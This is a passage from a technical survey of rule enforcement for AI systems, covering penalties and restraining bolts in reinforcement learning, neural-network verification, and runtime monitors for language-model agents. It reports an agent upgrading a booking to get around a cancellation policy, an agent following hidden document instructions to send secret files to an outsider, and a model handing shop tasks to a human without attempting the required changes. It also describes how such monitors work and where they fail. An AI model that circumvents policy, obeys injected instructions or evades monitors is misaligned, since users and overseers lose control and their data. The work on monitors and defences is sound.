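The simplest way to put a rule into the reward is to subtract a penalty for each violation, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. If eating a ghost earns 200 points and the penalty is 150, an agent that maximizes its return will still eat ghosts. Very large penalties can interfere with learning the task. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grids, an unshielded agent with large penalties never reached the maximum reward.

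Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses the supervisor's theorem prover during training to determine which of the agent's actions to penalize. The agent learns to avoid violations as an objective separate from its task, and Neufeld reports that the method works regardless of the size of the penalty. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, adds a count of violations so that the method can handle a wider range of rulebooks.

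*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a later design with one value function for violations and another for reward. The agent first narrows its choice to the actions with the best value for violations, then uses reward to choose among them. This is a strict priority order like Drechsler and Plump's, so no amount of reward can outweigh a worse value for violations. But the agent estimates both value functions from experience, and the order gives no protection if the agent has underestimated how often an action leads to a violation.

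### Restraining bolts

Some rules refer to things the agent cannot perceive. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) address this problem with a method named after the device that limits what droids can do in *Star Wars*. In one example, a robot at a party must serve each guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. The robot can locate people and objects, but cannot recognize individuals or remember who has received what.

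The restraining bolt is a separate component with its own sensors. It translates the rule from temporal logic into an automaton, a small machine whose state records how much of the rule the robot has fulfilled. It sends the robot only this state and an extra reward for satisfying the rule, so the robot never learns anyone's age. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the combined problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning on pairs of the robot's state and the automaton's state, so standard algorithms can solve it.

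They tested this in simulation. In the game *Breakout*, the agents had to clear columns of bricks from left to right, and in an educational game a robot had to visit coloured cells in a set order. Training took between three minutes and an hour. They set the time limits long enough for the agents to find a strategy that followed the rule, and they reported learning curves and scores.

The theorem concerns finding the strategy with the highest total reward. That strategy obeys the rule only if the bolt's reward outweighs whatever the agent could gain by breaking it, and De Giacomo and colleagues do not cover how to set the reward's scale. Their proof also assumes that the robot's state and the automaton's state are enough to predict what happens next. For example, if an adult and a child swapped seats after training, a robot that had learned where to take the wine could not detect the swap.

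Rewarding compliance also causes a problem with duties that arise after a breach. If the clinic's assistant were rewarded for each required notification it sent, it could get more reward by leaking records so that it had more notifications to send. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) modifies the bolt so that the agent minimizes penalties for violations instead. The paper reports case studies with contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and duties over time.

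### Improving a strategy within a constraint

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep the rule out of the reward. Their logic builds on the one Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used for driving, but compares actions by their expected value, so it accounts for how likely another driver is to enter the lane. An obligation sets a condition on probability, such as "with probability at least 0.85, the robot reaches the goal without first entering a hazard". The task is to find the highest-return strategy that satisfies the obligation.

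The algorithm starts with a strategy that satisfies the obligation, then goes through the states one by one. In each state, it calculates the probability of success after every available action, discards the actions whose probability falls below the threshold, and switches to the most valuable remaining action if that raises the return. It stops when no single change helps. Makarova and Abbas prove that the resulting strategy satisfies the obligation and that no single permitted change would improve it, though a better strategy may exist.

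The proof has a gap for the algorithm as Makarova and Abbas state it. Suppose the robot's first step leads to a corridor half the time and to a dead end otherwise, and that it always reaches the goal from the corridor. This exactly meets an obligation to reach the goal with probability at least 0.5. In the corridor, an action with a higher reward that reaches the goal only half the time still passes the test, because 0.5 meets the threshold. But switching to that action lowers the overall probability of reaching the goal to 0.25. Checking the finished strategy would reveal the violation, and Makarova and Abbas included such a check in their experiments.

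The experiments used two very small test problems, with four and six states, and each reported run took less than 0.2 seconds. In the four-state problem, the best strategy had a value of 71.05 under an obligation to reach a certain state with probability at least 0.4. The best value was 69.98 when the obligation was instead to reach another state, without first entering that one, with probability at least 0.56. This second obligation therefore lowered the best possible value by at least 1.5%. In the six-state problem, the algorithm got stuck on inferior strategies. Adding random changes helped, but for the obligation about hazards, at most 42 of 100 runs found the best strategy. The algorithm also needs the exact probability of every transition. An agent that learns by trial and error normally doesn't have these probabilities, so the method is closer to planning than to learning from experience.

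### Rules in the training loss

Neural networks that classify or predict, instead of collecting rewards, learn by reducing a loss, a number that measures their errors on training examples. A designer can add a term that measures how far the outputs are from satisfying a logical rule. For semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, this term is

L = −log P(rule holds)

P is the sum of the probabilities of all combinations of true and false outputs that satisfy the rule, treating the outputs as independent. Suppose a network processes the clinic's messages and outputs a probability of 0.8 that the patient has consented and 0.5 that the assistant should disclose the record. Only disclosure without consent breaks the rule, and its probability is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. So P = 0.9 and L = −log 0.9, or about 0.105.

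Training can reduce L by making disclosure less likely or by making the network more confident that the patient has consented. If that confidence rises to 0.98, L falls to about 0.01, even though the patient's message is unchanged. Labelled examples of real consent counteract the second effect, but the rule itself favours neither solution.

Logic Tensor Networks, a framework that Serafini and d'Avila Garcez proposed in 2016, give every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A neural network can compute the degree to which "this message gives consent" is true, and arithmetic operations replace "and", "or" and "if ... then". "For all patients" becomes a kind of average over the patients in the data. Training then adjusts the networks to make the rules as true as possible.

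Penalties and losses of this kind can make violations rarer, but they don't guarantee that the trained network obeys the rule. Training lowers an average loss over sampled cases, and it may leave some violations in place if removing them would hurt task performance. An average semantic loss of 0.001 over a thousand cases could mean a tiny risk in each one, or no risk in 999 and a 63% chance of a breach in the last. Even a loss of zero on every training example would not show how the network handles a message it has never seen. An engineer who wants to rule out violations on unseen messages has to prove something about the trained weights or keep a component such as a shield between the network and its actions.

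## Proving properties of a neural network

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so a proof can cover inputs that the network has never met. The property usually has this form:

for every input x in region R, the output f(x) lies in set S

For example, R might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, and S every output that ranks "stop sign" highest. The checker works on the actual weights, so it doesn't need a separate description of how the network decides. Such a description could be wrong, just as a shield's map of the floor could be. The weak points are usually R and S, because someone has to choose them.

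### A loan network with one unit

Most of the networks that researchers verify are built from ReLU units. ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0, so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose a lender uses an invented network with a single unit:

score = ReLU(x − 0.2a)

Here x is the applicant's income on a scale from 0 to 1, and a is a protected attribute, such as sex, recorded as 0 or 1. The lender approves the loan if the score is at least 0.5. Individual fairness requires that two applicants who differ only in a get the same decision. At x = 0.6, the score is 0.6 if a = 0 and 0.4 if a = 1. The lender approves the first applicant and refuses the second, so the pair is a counterexample to individual fairness.

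The network may still treat both groups alike at other incomes. Interval bounds can prove this by carrying a range of values, instead of a single value, through each operation. For incomes from 0.8 to 1:

- 0.2a lies between 0 and 0.2.
- x − 0.2a lies between 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and 1 − 0 = 1.
- ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the score lies between 0.6 and 1.

Every score in this range is at least 0.5, so the lender approves everyone with an income of 0.8 or more, whatever their group. This calculation covers all such incomes without testing each one.

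The bounds must be sound. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) explains that sound bounds contain every value that can occur. They may also contain values that cannot. If the whole range satisfies the property, the property is proved. If part of the range does not, the network may or may not violate the property, because the values in that part may never occur.

Suppose the lender asks how much the attribute changes the score for incomes from 0.8 to 1. The true difference is always 0.2. Interval bounds put one group's scores between 0.8 and 1 and the other's between 0.6 and 0.8, so they allow any difference from 0 to 0.4. The bounds ignore the fact that both scores come from the same income. In a deep network, this imprecision builds up from layer to layer until the bounds are too wide to prove anything.

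Newer tools reduce the loss by carrying linear expressions instead of plain numbers. In this example, the scores are x and x − 0.2, and subtracting them gives exactly 0.2. If a unit's input z can be negative or positive, with l < 0 as its lowest value and u > 0 as its highest, the tool encloses ReLU between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

α,β-CROWN, the winner of the field's annual competition according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, searches for settings that make the final bounds as tight as possible.

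### Splitting ReLU units into cases

An exact answer is possible because each ReLU unit has only two cases. If its input is at least 0, the unit is active and outputs that input. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Once the checker fixes a case for every unit, the whole network is a linear function, and standard methods can solve the remaining constraints.

To find unfair decisions in the loan network, the checker looks for an income at which the lender approves applicants with a = 0 and refuses those with a = 1. Approval at a = 0 requires x ≥ 0.5. That leaves two cases for the applicant with a = 1:

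- If the unit is active, x ≥ 0.2 and refusal requires x − 0.2 < 0.5. Incomes from 0.5 up to, but not including, 0.7 satisfy all the constraints.
- If the unit is inactive, x ≤ 0.2, which contradicts x ≥ 0.5.

No income produces the opposite pair of decisions, so the checker has found every unfair case, and the network is fair at all other incomes.

A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Each ACAS Xu network for preventing mid-air collisions has 300 units, which would allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues introduced an SMT solver that avoids checking most of them. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, corrects them as it proceeds, and splits a unit into cases only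 when necessary. With this approach, Reluplex could analyse networks about ten times larger than earlier techniques could.

Katz and colleagues also showed that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a proposed answer is quick to check, since only a linear problem remains once the active units are specified. It is also as hard as any other problem in NP because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three parts, such as "p or q or not r".

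The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark uses this idea to test verifiers on questions with known answers. Each logical variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The clause above can become the unit

ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r))

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this unit outputs 0 when the clause is true and 1 when it is false. Other units rule out values between 0 and 1. For instance, ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) is 0 only if p is 0 or 1. The formula has a solution if some input makes all these expressions 0 at once. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem, and most computer scientists believe no such program exists.

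This result is about the worst case, and many trained networks are much easier to verify. An exact method is also guaranteed to finish eventually for a fixed ReLU network and a region defined by linear constraints, although no such guarantee is possible for programs in general.

### Branch and bound

The most successful verifiers calculate cheap bounds first and split the problem only where the bounds are inconclusive. This is called branch and bound. For the loan network, it might go as follows:

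1. For incomes from 0 to 1, the scores range from 0 to 1, which settles nothing. The verifier splits the incomes at 0.5.
2. Below 0.5, every score is below 0.5. The lender refuses both groups, so this part is fair.
3. From 0.5 to 1, the lender approves everyone with a = 0, but scores for a = 1 range from 0.3 to 0.8. The verifier splits again at 0.75.
4. From 0.75 to 1, scores for a = 1 range from 0.55 to 0.8. The lender approves both groups, so this part is fair too.
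5. From 0.5 to 0.75, scores for a = 1 range from 0.3 to 0.55. The verifier tries an income of 0.6 and finds the counterexample.

Splitting the input works well when there are few input numbers. A small colour image has 3,072, too many to split, so verifiers usually split ReLU units into their active and inactive cases instead. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, splits inputs for small problems and units for larger ReLU networks.

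### Fairness in real networks

*Fairify* (Biswas, 2022) applies similar ideas to individual fairness. This property covers the entire input space, whereas most verification questions concern small changes to one example. Checking it requires comparing the network's outputs for two people who differ in race, sex or age. Fairify divides the input space into parts and simplifies the network for each part, for example by removing units that are inactive throughout it. An SMT solver then proves fairness or finds a pair of people whom the network treats differently. Biswas evaluated the method on 25 real-world networks from four sources.

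*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) used Fairify to prove fairness over the whole input space for initialised networks on several datasets, before any training on the data. For the trained classifiers, the paper reports empirical tests. In these tests, classifiers trained in the ordinary way met the fairness condition in 96.8% of cases on the Census data, but in only 25.6% on the Law School data.

A proof of individual fairness also does not rule out indirect discrimination. Suppose the lender replaces the protected attribute in the loan network with the applicant's neighbourhood, again recorded as 0 or 1. The network no longer receives the attribute, so changing it cannot change the decision. The network is therefore fair by this definition, but if nearly everyone with a = 1 lives in neighbourhood 1, the lender will refuse almost the same people as before.

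### Checking recorded decisions

Priya T.V. and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, report verifying the fairness of COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and of an AI system that predicts loan approvals. They write the rules in standard deontic logic with added temporal operators and use Z3 to check them against decisions recorded in public datasets. They state that this does not cover the systems' internal architecture or learned weights.

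They also prove theorems from stated axioms about predicates such as "ethical", "fair" and "biased". These theorems apply to a real system only if the axioms are true of it, and some of the axioms are implausible. One theorem is that a system that is biased in training but keeps learning will eventually be unbiased in use. The proof is valid, but only because one of the axioms is that every system that keeps learning eventually loses its bias. Another axiom is that a system is ethical if it relies on an external algorithm to explain its decisions. A further axiom is that ethical systems are fair, so attaching an explanation tool to any system would guarantee that it is fair.

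For the COMPAS study, Priya and Rao link each predicate to a column of the dataset. A risk score of 5 or more counts as labelling someone a recidivist, and the predicate for sensitive attributes is true if the record gives the person's race as African-American. They report these results:

| Property | COMPAS |
|---|---|
| It may assess people who have prior offences | Satisfied |
| It must make assessments without using sensitive attributes | Violated |
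| It must not label people recidivists because of sensitive attributes | Violated |
| It must not label people recidivists if they have no prior offences | Violated |
| People labelled recidivists can eventually appeal | Satisfied |

These results are weak evidence of bias in COMPAS because the formulas don't match the English rules, although researchers have other reasons to worry about bias in the system. The third property is written as ¬P(η → σ), where η means that the person is African-American and σ means that COMPAS labels them a recidivist. In standard deontic logic, forbidding "if η then σ" means requiring η to be true and σ to be false. The formula therefore requires every defendant to be African-American and not labelled a recidivist, which no realistic dataset would satisfy. The problem with the second property is that its predicate for "the system assesses this person" is linked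 to a column that records whether the person reoffended.

Priya and Rao express the duty to give every loan applicant a decision as a duty to approve or not approve the loan. That is a logical truth, so even a system that never answered anyone would satisfy it. Another of their loan properties requires the same outcome for applicants with similar credit scores and incomes. It suits recorded data better because a pair of records could violate it.

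Even with better formulas, a check of past decisions covers only the people in the dataset. It also can't show whether someone's race or sex changed the decision, since the dataset lists only one race and sex for each person. To find that out, an engineer has to analyse the system itself or run it again with the person's race or sex changed. Priya and Rao acknowledge that their definition covers only some of what people mean by fairness, and present the logic as a starting point.

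### What verifiers can handle now

The 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks in its main track, up from 16 the year before, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported the results. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The networks varied enormously in size:

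| Network's task | Parameters | Input numbers | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| Preventing aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Classifying images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| Classifying images into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| Classifying large images (VGGNet16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 |

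The 94% figure is weak evidence of how many networks in everyday use could be verified. Nearly a third of the questions come from the sentence benchmark, whose networks are tiny, and people who propose benchmarks choose questions that suit the competition's time limits. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the questions about VGGNet16 allow only one pixel to change, so most possible inputs are irrelevant.

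Verifiable networks also tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include results for networks trained to make robustness easier to prove. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, one such network classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was correct and would stay the same if each pixel changed by up to 2/255. For another network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Some of the gap between accuracy and proven robustness is due to real counterexamples, and some to images for which the verifier couldn't reach a result within 1,000 seconds.

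A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. In the main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though α,β-CROWN did so only once. Vibecheck, which came second, had no such failures, even though its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Many verifiers also treat computer arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so a network very close to the boundary of a property may behave differently when it runs. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as a proof assistant does.

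### Why language models are harder

A language model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, has about 50 times as many as VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition, and about 90,000 times as many as the larger of the two transformers in the image-classification benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team kept those two transformers small, with two or three layers, because transformers are difficult to verify. Transformers contain operations that multiply computed values together, and these operations cannot be split into a few linear cases as ReLU units can.

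Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, obtained tighter bounds for transformers and verified many cases that existing methods could not. Their advantage grew with the depth of the network. Memory also limits verification, because standard programs keep the weights and the coefficients of the bounds on a single graphics processor. To address this, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapted techniques that developers use to train large networks across several processors. More memory lets a verifier handle larger networks, but it does not tighten loose bounds.

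Even a verifier that could handle a language model of any size would need a region of inputs to check. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), bound-based methods had handled networks with up to a million neurons, but most work concerned small changes to images. The region is easy to define for images because each pixel can be allowed to change by up to a set amount. Nobody knows how to define a region that contains exactly the requests for harmful help. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁹⁰ possible messages of 20 tokens. Changing one word can turn a question about preventing a poisoning into one about causing it, while the same dangerous request in another language may share no words with the original.

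The sentence benchmark shows how close researchers have come. Its two networks classify questions on sensitive subjects, such as whether the user is talking to a robot. For each question, its designers did the following:

1. They made variants that were meant to keep the meaning, by changing characters and words and by having a language model paraphrase the sentence.
2. A separate network, Sentence-BERT, helped turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers.
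3. They drew the smallest box in this 30-dimensional space that contained all the variants.
4. A verifier tried to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

A successful proof covers every point in the box, including points that don't correspond to any sentence. It doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, which maps each sentence to a point. The box may exclude paraphrases that the designers didn't generate and include sentences with a different meaning. An engineer could instead define the region as whatever a second network labels harmful, but the proof would then depend on the accuracy of those labels.

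### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

If researchers understood how a network computes its answers, they might be able to prove its properties with much less work. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reconstruct a network's learned algorithm from its weights. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses such explanations to prove properties of small transformers.

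Gross and colleagues trained 151 single-layer transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. By studying the weights, they found that the networks attend much more to larger numbers and then copy the number that gets the most attention. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

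The property they proved is a lower limit on accuracy, averaged over all possible inputs. The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. Other proofs use the explanation to avoid most of this work. One of them examines three parts of the network separately and considers only inputs with at most three different numbers, since order hardly matters. The shortest proofs use more of the explanation:

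| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Examine the parts separately | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than the first and still guarantees 95% accuracy. The third is even shorter, but its guarantee is much weaker because the explanation it uses does not match the weights perfectly. The parts left unexplained look like noise, and a proof must cover the worst case. Suppose a hundred unexplained parts can each shift a score by 1 in either direction. If the directions were random, the total shift would typically be about 10, but the proof must allow for 100. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of errors as a key challenge, and it would presumably be worse in a network with many layers.

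*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also uses these proofs to judge the explanations, since a more accurate explanation should give a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof. In related work, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) isolates the part of a transformer that seems to perform a task and turns claims about that part into statements that a solver can check over a finite set of inputs.

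Shorter proofs could help verification scale to language models, but the specification would still be missing. Gross and colleagues could define accuracy precisely because their task, finding the largest of four numbers, has an exact answer for every input. Their method extends to any formally defined measure of performance, but nobody has formally defined what counts as helping with a harmful request.

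## Checking a language-model agent's actions before they are carried out

A tool call is much easier to describe exactly than a request for harmful help. When an airline's assistant cancels a booking, it outputs a tool name and a few labelled values, such as `cancel_reservation(reservation_id="RES123", reason="other")`, and a formal rule can refer to these directly. Many researchers therefore put a runtime monitor between the language model and its tools, rather than proving anything about the model itself. The monitor can stop a bad call even if the model made it because it misunderstood the task or followed an instruction an attacker hid in a document.

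Most monitors handle a call in four steps:

1. Intercept the call before it has any effect.
2. Bind the rules' variables to values from the call's arguments, earlier results, the user's login or the conversation.
3. Evaluate the rules on those values.
4. Allow the call, block it, or escalate it to a person for approval.

Suppose the airline allows cancellations only within 24 hours of booking. The monitor takes the reservation number from the call and the booking time from an earlier lookup, calculates that 26 hours have passed, and blocks the call. It returns the reason to the language model, which can then explain the refusal to the customer.

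As with any such gate, the guarantee holds only if no relevant action can bypass the monitor and the monitor receives accurate facts, as Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*.

### Rules in a prompt and models as judges

The simplest alternative is to put the rules in the language model's prompt and rely on the model to follow them. *Soteria* reports how often four models did so on three sets of tasks. Two sets come from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some τ²-bench tasks require the agent to refuse a request and others require it to make the right change to a database. The third set consists of 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and programming jobs. The table gives conformance, the share of runs in which the agent broke no formal rule:

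| Model, with rules only in the prompt | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.0% | 86.0% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.0% | 90.4% | 51.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 88.6% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 87.7% | 55.8% |

These figures probably overstate how often the agents did something harmful, because many rules concern procedure. One airline rule requires the agent to call a particular tool to confirm that the passenger has not yet taken any of the flights. An agent that correctly concluded this from the flight dates would still break the rule. On Toolathlon, most violations came from writing a file without first looking at the folder or without reading the file back afterwards.

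Other violations were more serious. In one airline task, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class, apparently because business-class reservations can be cancelled, and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave full credit because the expected outcome was a cancellation.

Rules written in a prompt are least reliable when an attacker is trying to get around them. Palumbo and colleagues asked an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini to summarize a document that contained hidden instructions to send secret files to an outside address. The prompt told the agent not to leak data, but the agent sent the files in all five trials.

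Another approach is to have a second language model judge each call. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails framework can be set up this way. In *Soteria*'s airline tests, the judge raised conformance from 64% to 76% for GPT-5.4-mini but left Opus 4.6 at 82%.

Language-model judges did much better in *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025). The tests used Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks such as instructions hidden in tool results and false entries in an agent's memory. Without a defence, about 50% to 64% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. A language-model judge stopped every attack, but it also interfered with legitimate work. With the judge, agents completed 40% to 68% of their tasks, compared with 57% to 85% under VeriGuard's own monitor. Miculicich and colleagues conclude that strong models can already detect most violations, and that the harder problem is to block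 only the harmful part of what an agent is doing.

A formal check still has an advantage over a judge because it always returns the same verdict given the same facts and rules, and no wording in a document can change that verdict. This advantage shrinks if a language model supplies the facts, as in VeriGuard.

### Proving a plan before acting on it

Soteria combines a monitor with a plan that a program verifier checks in advance. Its developers write each rule as a formula about the record of tool calls. The rule about flights already taken is:

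∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true

The formula requires that every cancellation c come after (written ≺) a no-flights-flown check c′ that concerned the same reservation (rid) and returned "true". Without the same-reservation condition, an agent could check one reservation and cancel another. Without the "true" condition, it could run the check, learn that the passenger had already flown, and cancel anyway.

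Other formulas describe where a value came from. One requires the amount of a refund to derive from a lookup of the reservation, so the agent cannot make up a number. This alone doesn't make the amount correct, because an agent that doubled the figure from the lookup would still satisfy the formula.

Before the agent calls any tools, the language model writes a plan in a small programming language. Each state in the plan makes at most one call and then moves to another state, depending on the results so far. A first attempt at a cancellation might be:

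1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate the hours since booking.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, refuse.

This plan looks sensible but leaves out the check for flights already taken. Soteria translates it into Dafny, a language with a verifier that tries to prove statements about every possible run of a program. The translation adds a step counter and a log for each type of call the rules mention. Dafny must prove that, at every end state, each entry in the cancellation log has an entry in the no-flights-flown log with an earlier step number, the same reservation and the result "true".

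In the branch that cancels, the cancellation log has one entry and the other log is empty, so the proof fails. Soteria rejects the plan and reports to the language model which rule the plan broke. The model can retry up to eight times. Dafny also checks that each call meets its tool's requirements and that the plan never reaches a point where it has no permitted next step.

Short plans are easier to get right, so Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

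The proof holds only if the tools behave as described. It also covers only the plan, which the language model may depart from when it acts. If the model runs out of retries, Soteria goes ahead with a plan that Dafny has only partly verified. A monitor therefore also checks every call. It adds the proposed call to the record, evaluates the formulas and blocks the call if any formula fails. This requires no solver, because the record is a finite list of known values. If the model tries to cancel too early, the monitor reports the missing check, and the plan shows the model how to continue.

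Some rules depend on what a call returns, and the monitor can finish checking those only after the call has taken effect.

### What Soteria's results measure

Soteria's developers tested it on 207 tasks with the same four models. Opus 4.6 produced these results:

| | Airline (50 tasks) | Shop (114 tasks) | Toolathlon (43 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, rules in prompt | 64.0% | 53.5% | 30.2% |
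| Completed with no violation, rules in prompt | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| Violations, rules in prompt | 11 | 17 | 34 |
| Completed with Soteria | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |
| Violations with Soteria | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No model broke a rule under Soteria. However, the developers scored conformance with the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so a working monitor should produce a perfect score almost automatically. The result shows that the monitor enforced its formulas, but it is not independent evidence that the agents followed the airline's policy, since a mistake in a formula would affect both the monitor and the score. The developers also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results.

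This could matter in cases like the upgrade to business class, which *Soteria* calls a workaround the policy does not permit. The monitor would have blocked the cancellation that followed, because the agent had skipped the check for flights already taken. But the published cancellation formulas allow any business-class reservation to be cancelled after a successful check. If the agent had upgraded the booking, looked it up again and run the check, it would have satisfied both formulas.

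The developers added Soteria's components one at a time in airline tests with two smaller models:

| Components | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

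Only the monitor brought violations to zero. Verifying the plan had little effect on its own, presumably because the models often departed from it. The experiment did not test a monitor without a plan, so it cannot show how much the plan adds to the monitor.

Plans seem to have helped Opus 4.6 in a different way, by getting it to act. Without Soteria, it often looked up everything it needed for a shop task and then handed the customer to a human. It attempted the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. Soteria's plan specified which change to make, and Opus 4.6 then attempted it every time. Much of the improvement in the shop tasks therefore came from the agent attempting more of the required changes, not from stopping violations.

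The agents tested without Soteria may also have been unusually weak. Palumbo and colleagues ran the same 114 shop tasks with an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded 88.4% of the time with the rules only in its prompt. Opus 4.6 succeeded 90.4% of the time with Soteria and 53.5% without it. The two studies used different simulated customers, and the models in the Soteria study ran at low reasoning effort. A better-configured agent would probably gain less from Soteria.

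The Toolathlon results don't fully support the developers' conclusion that safety and usefulness need not be traded off. Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks without Soteria and only 8 with it. The number completed without a violation rose from 5 to 8, so Soteria looks better if breaking a rule makes the work worthless. That assumption is reasonable for a rule against deleting data, but many users would accept a correct file even if the agent had not read it back.

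Soteria also raised the average cost of an airline task with Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80, because the agent makes a new plan after each message from the customer. On Toolathlon, which needs only one plan per task, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

### What different monitors can express

Monitors differ mainly in how much of an agent's activity their rules can refer to. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule consists of a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to make a payment above a limit, the user must confirm it first.

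*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) uses the solver Z3 to check individual tool calls against an airline's policy. A language model extracts the relevant facts from the conversation, such as the cabin class and the time of booking. Z3 then checks whether those facts and the policy are consistent with the call being permitted. If they are, the call goes ahead.

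This query lets Z3 fill in missing facts in the agent's favor. If it is not known whether the passenger has insurance, Z3 can assume that the passenger is insured and allow the cancellation. A more cautious monitor would block the call if the known facts left any way for it to be forbidden.

VeriGuard has a language model write a Python function that decides whether an action is allowed, along with conditions that the function must meet. Nagini, a program verifier, then proves that the function meets those conditions. When the agent acts, a language model reads the agent's data and fills in the function's arguments, a step that the proof doesn't cover. In one test of rules for web browsing, with GPT-4o, the rules in fact allowed about 9% of the actions that VeriGuard blocked. On Agent Security Bench, the proof made no measurable difference to security, because earlier stages, which clarified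 the rules and tested the code, had already reduced successful attacks to zero.

A check that examines only the current call cannot enforce the rule about flights already taken, unless someone supplies the result of the earlier check as a fact. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses rules about the whole record of a run. A rule can forbid an event or require one event before or after another. It can also require both events to involve the same value.

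The main example is an agent that processes video for a self-driving car. The agent estimates the camera's motion, uses the estimate to pick out moving objects, and passes the result to the software that plans the car's route. Each call looks normal and the final result passes validation, but the agent doesn't validate the motion estimate, and an error in it could hide a pedestrian. VIGIL's rule requires the agent to validate each motion estimate before using it. Z3 finds the violation and identifies the step at fault.

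A single list of events is less suitable when several agents work at once, because an event may come earlier in the list without having influenced a later one. FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built, records events in a graph. An edge from one event to another means that the first may have influenced the second. Its rules use Datalog, a database language in which a definition can refer to itself:

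```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on such input, directly or indirectly. A similar pair of rules defines "HasSecret". The last line blocks any message to an outsider that may have been influenced by untrusted input and may contain a secret.

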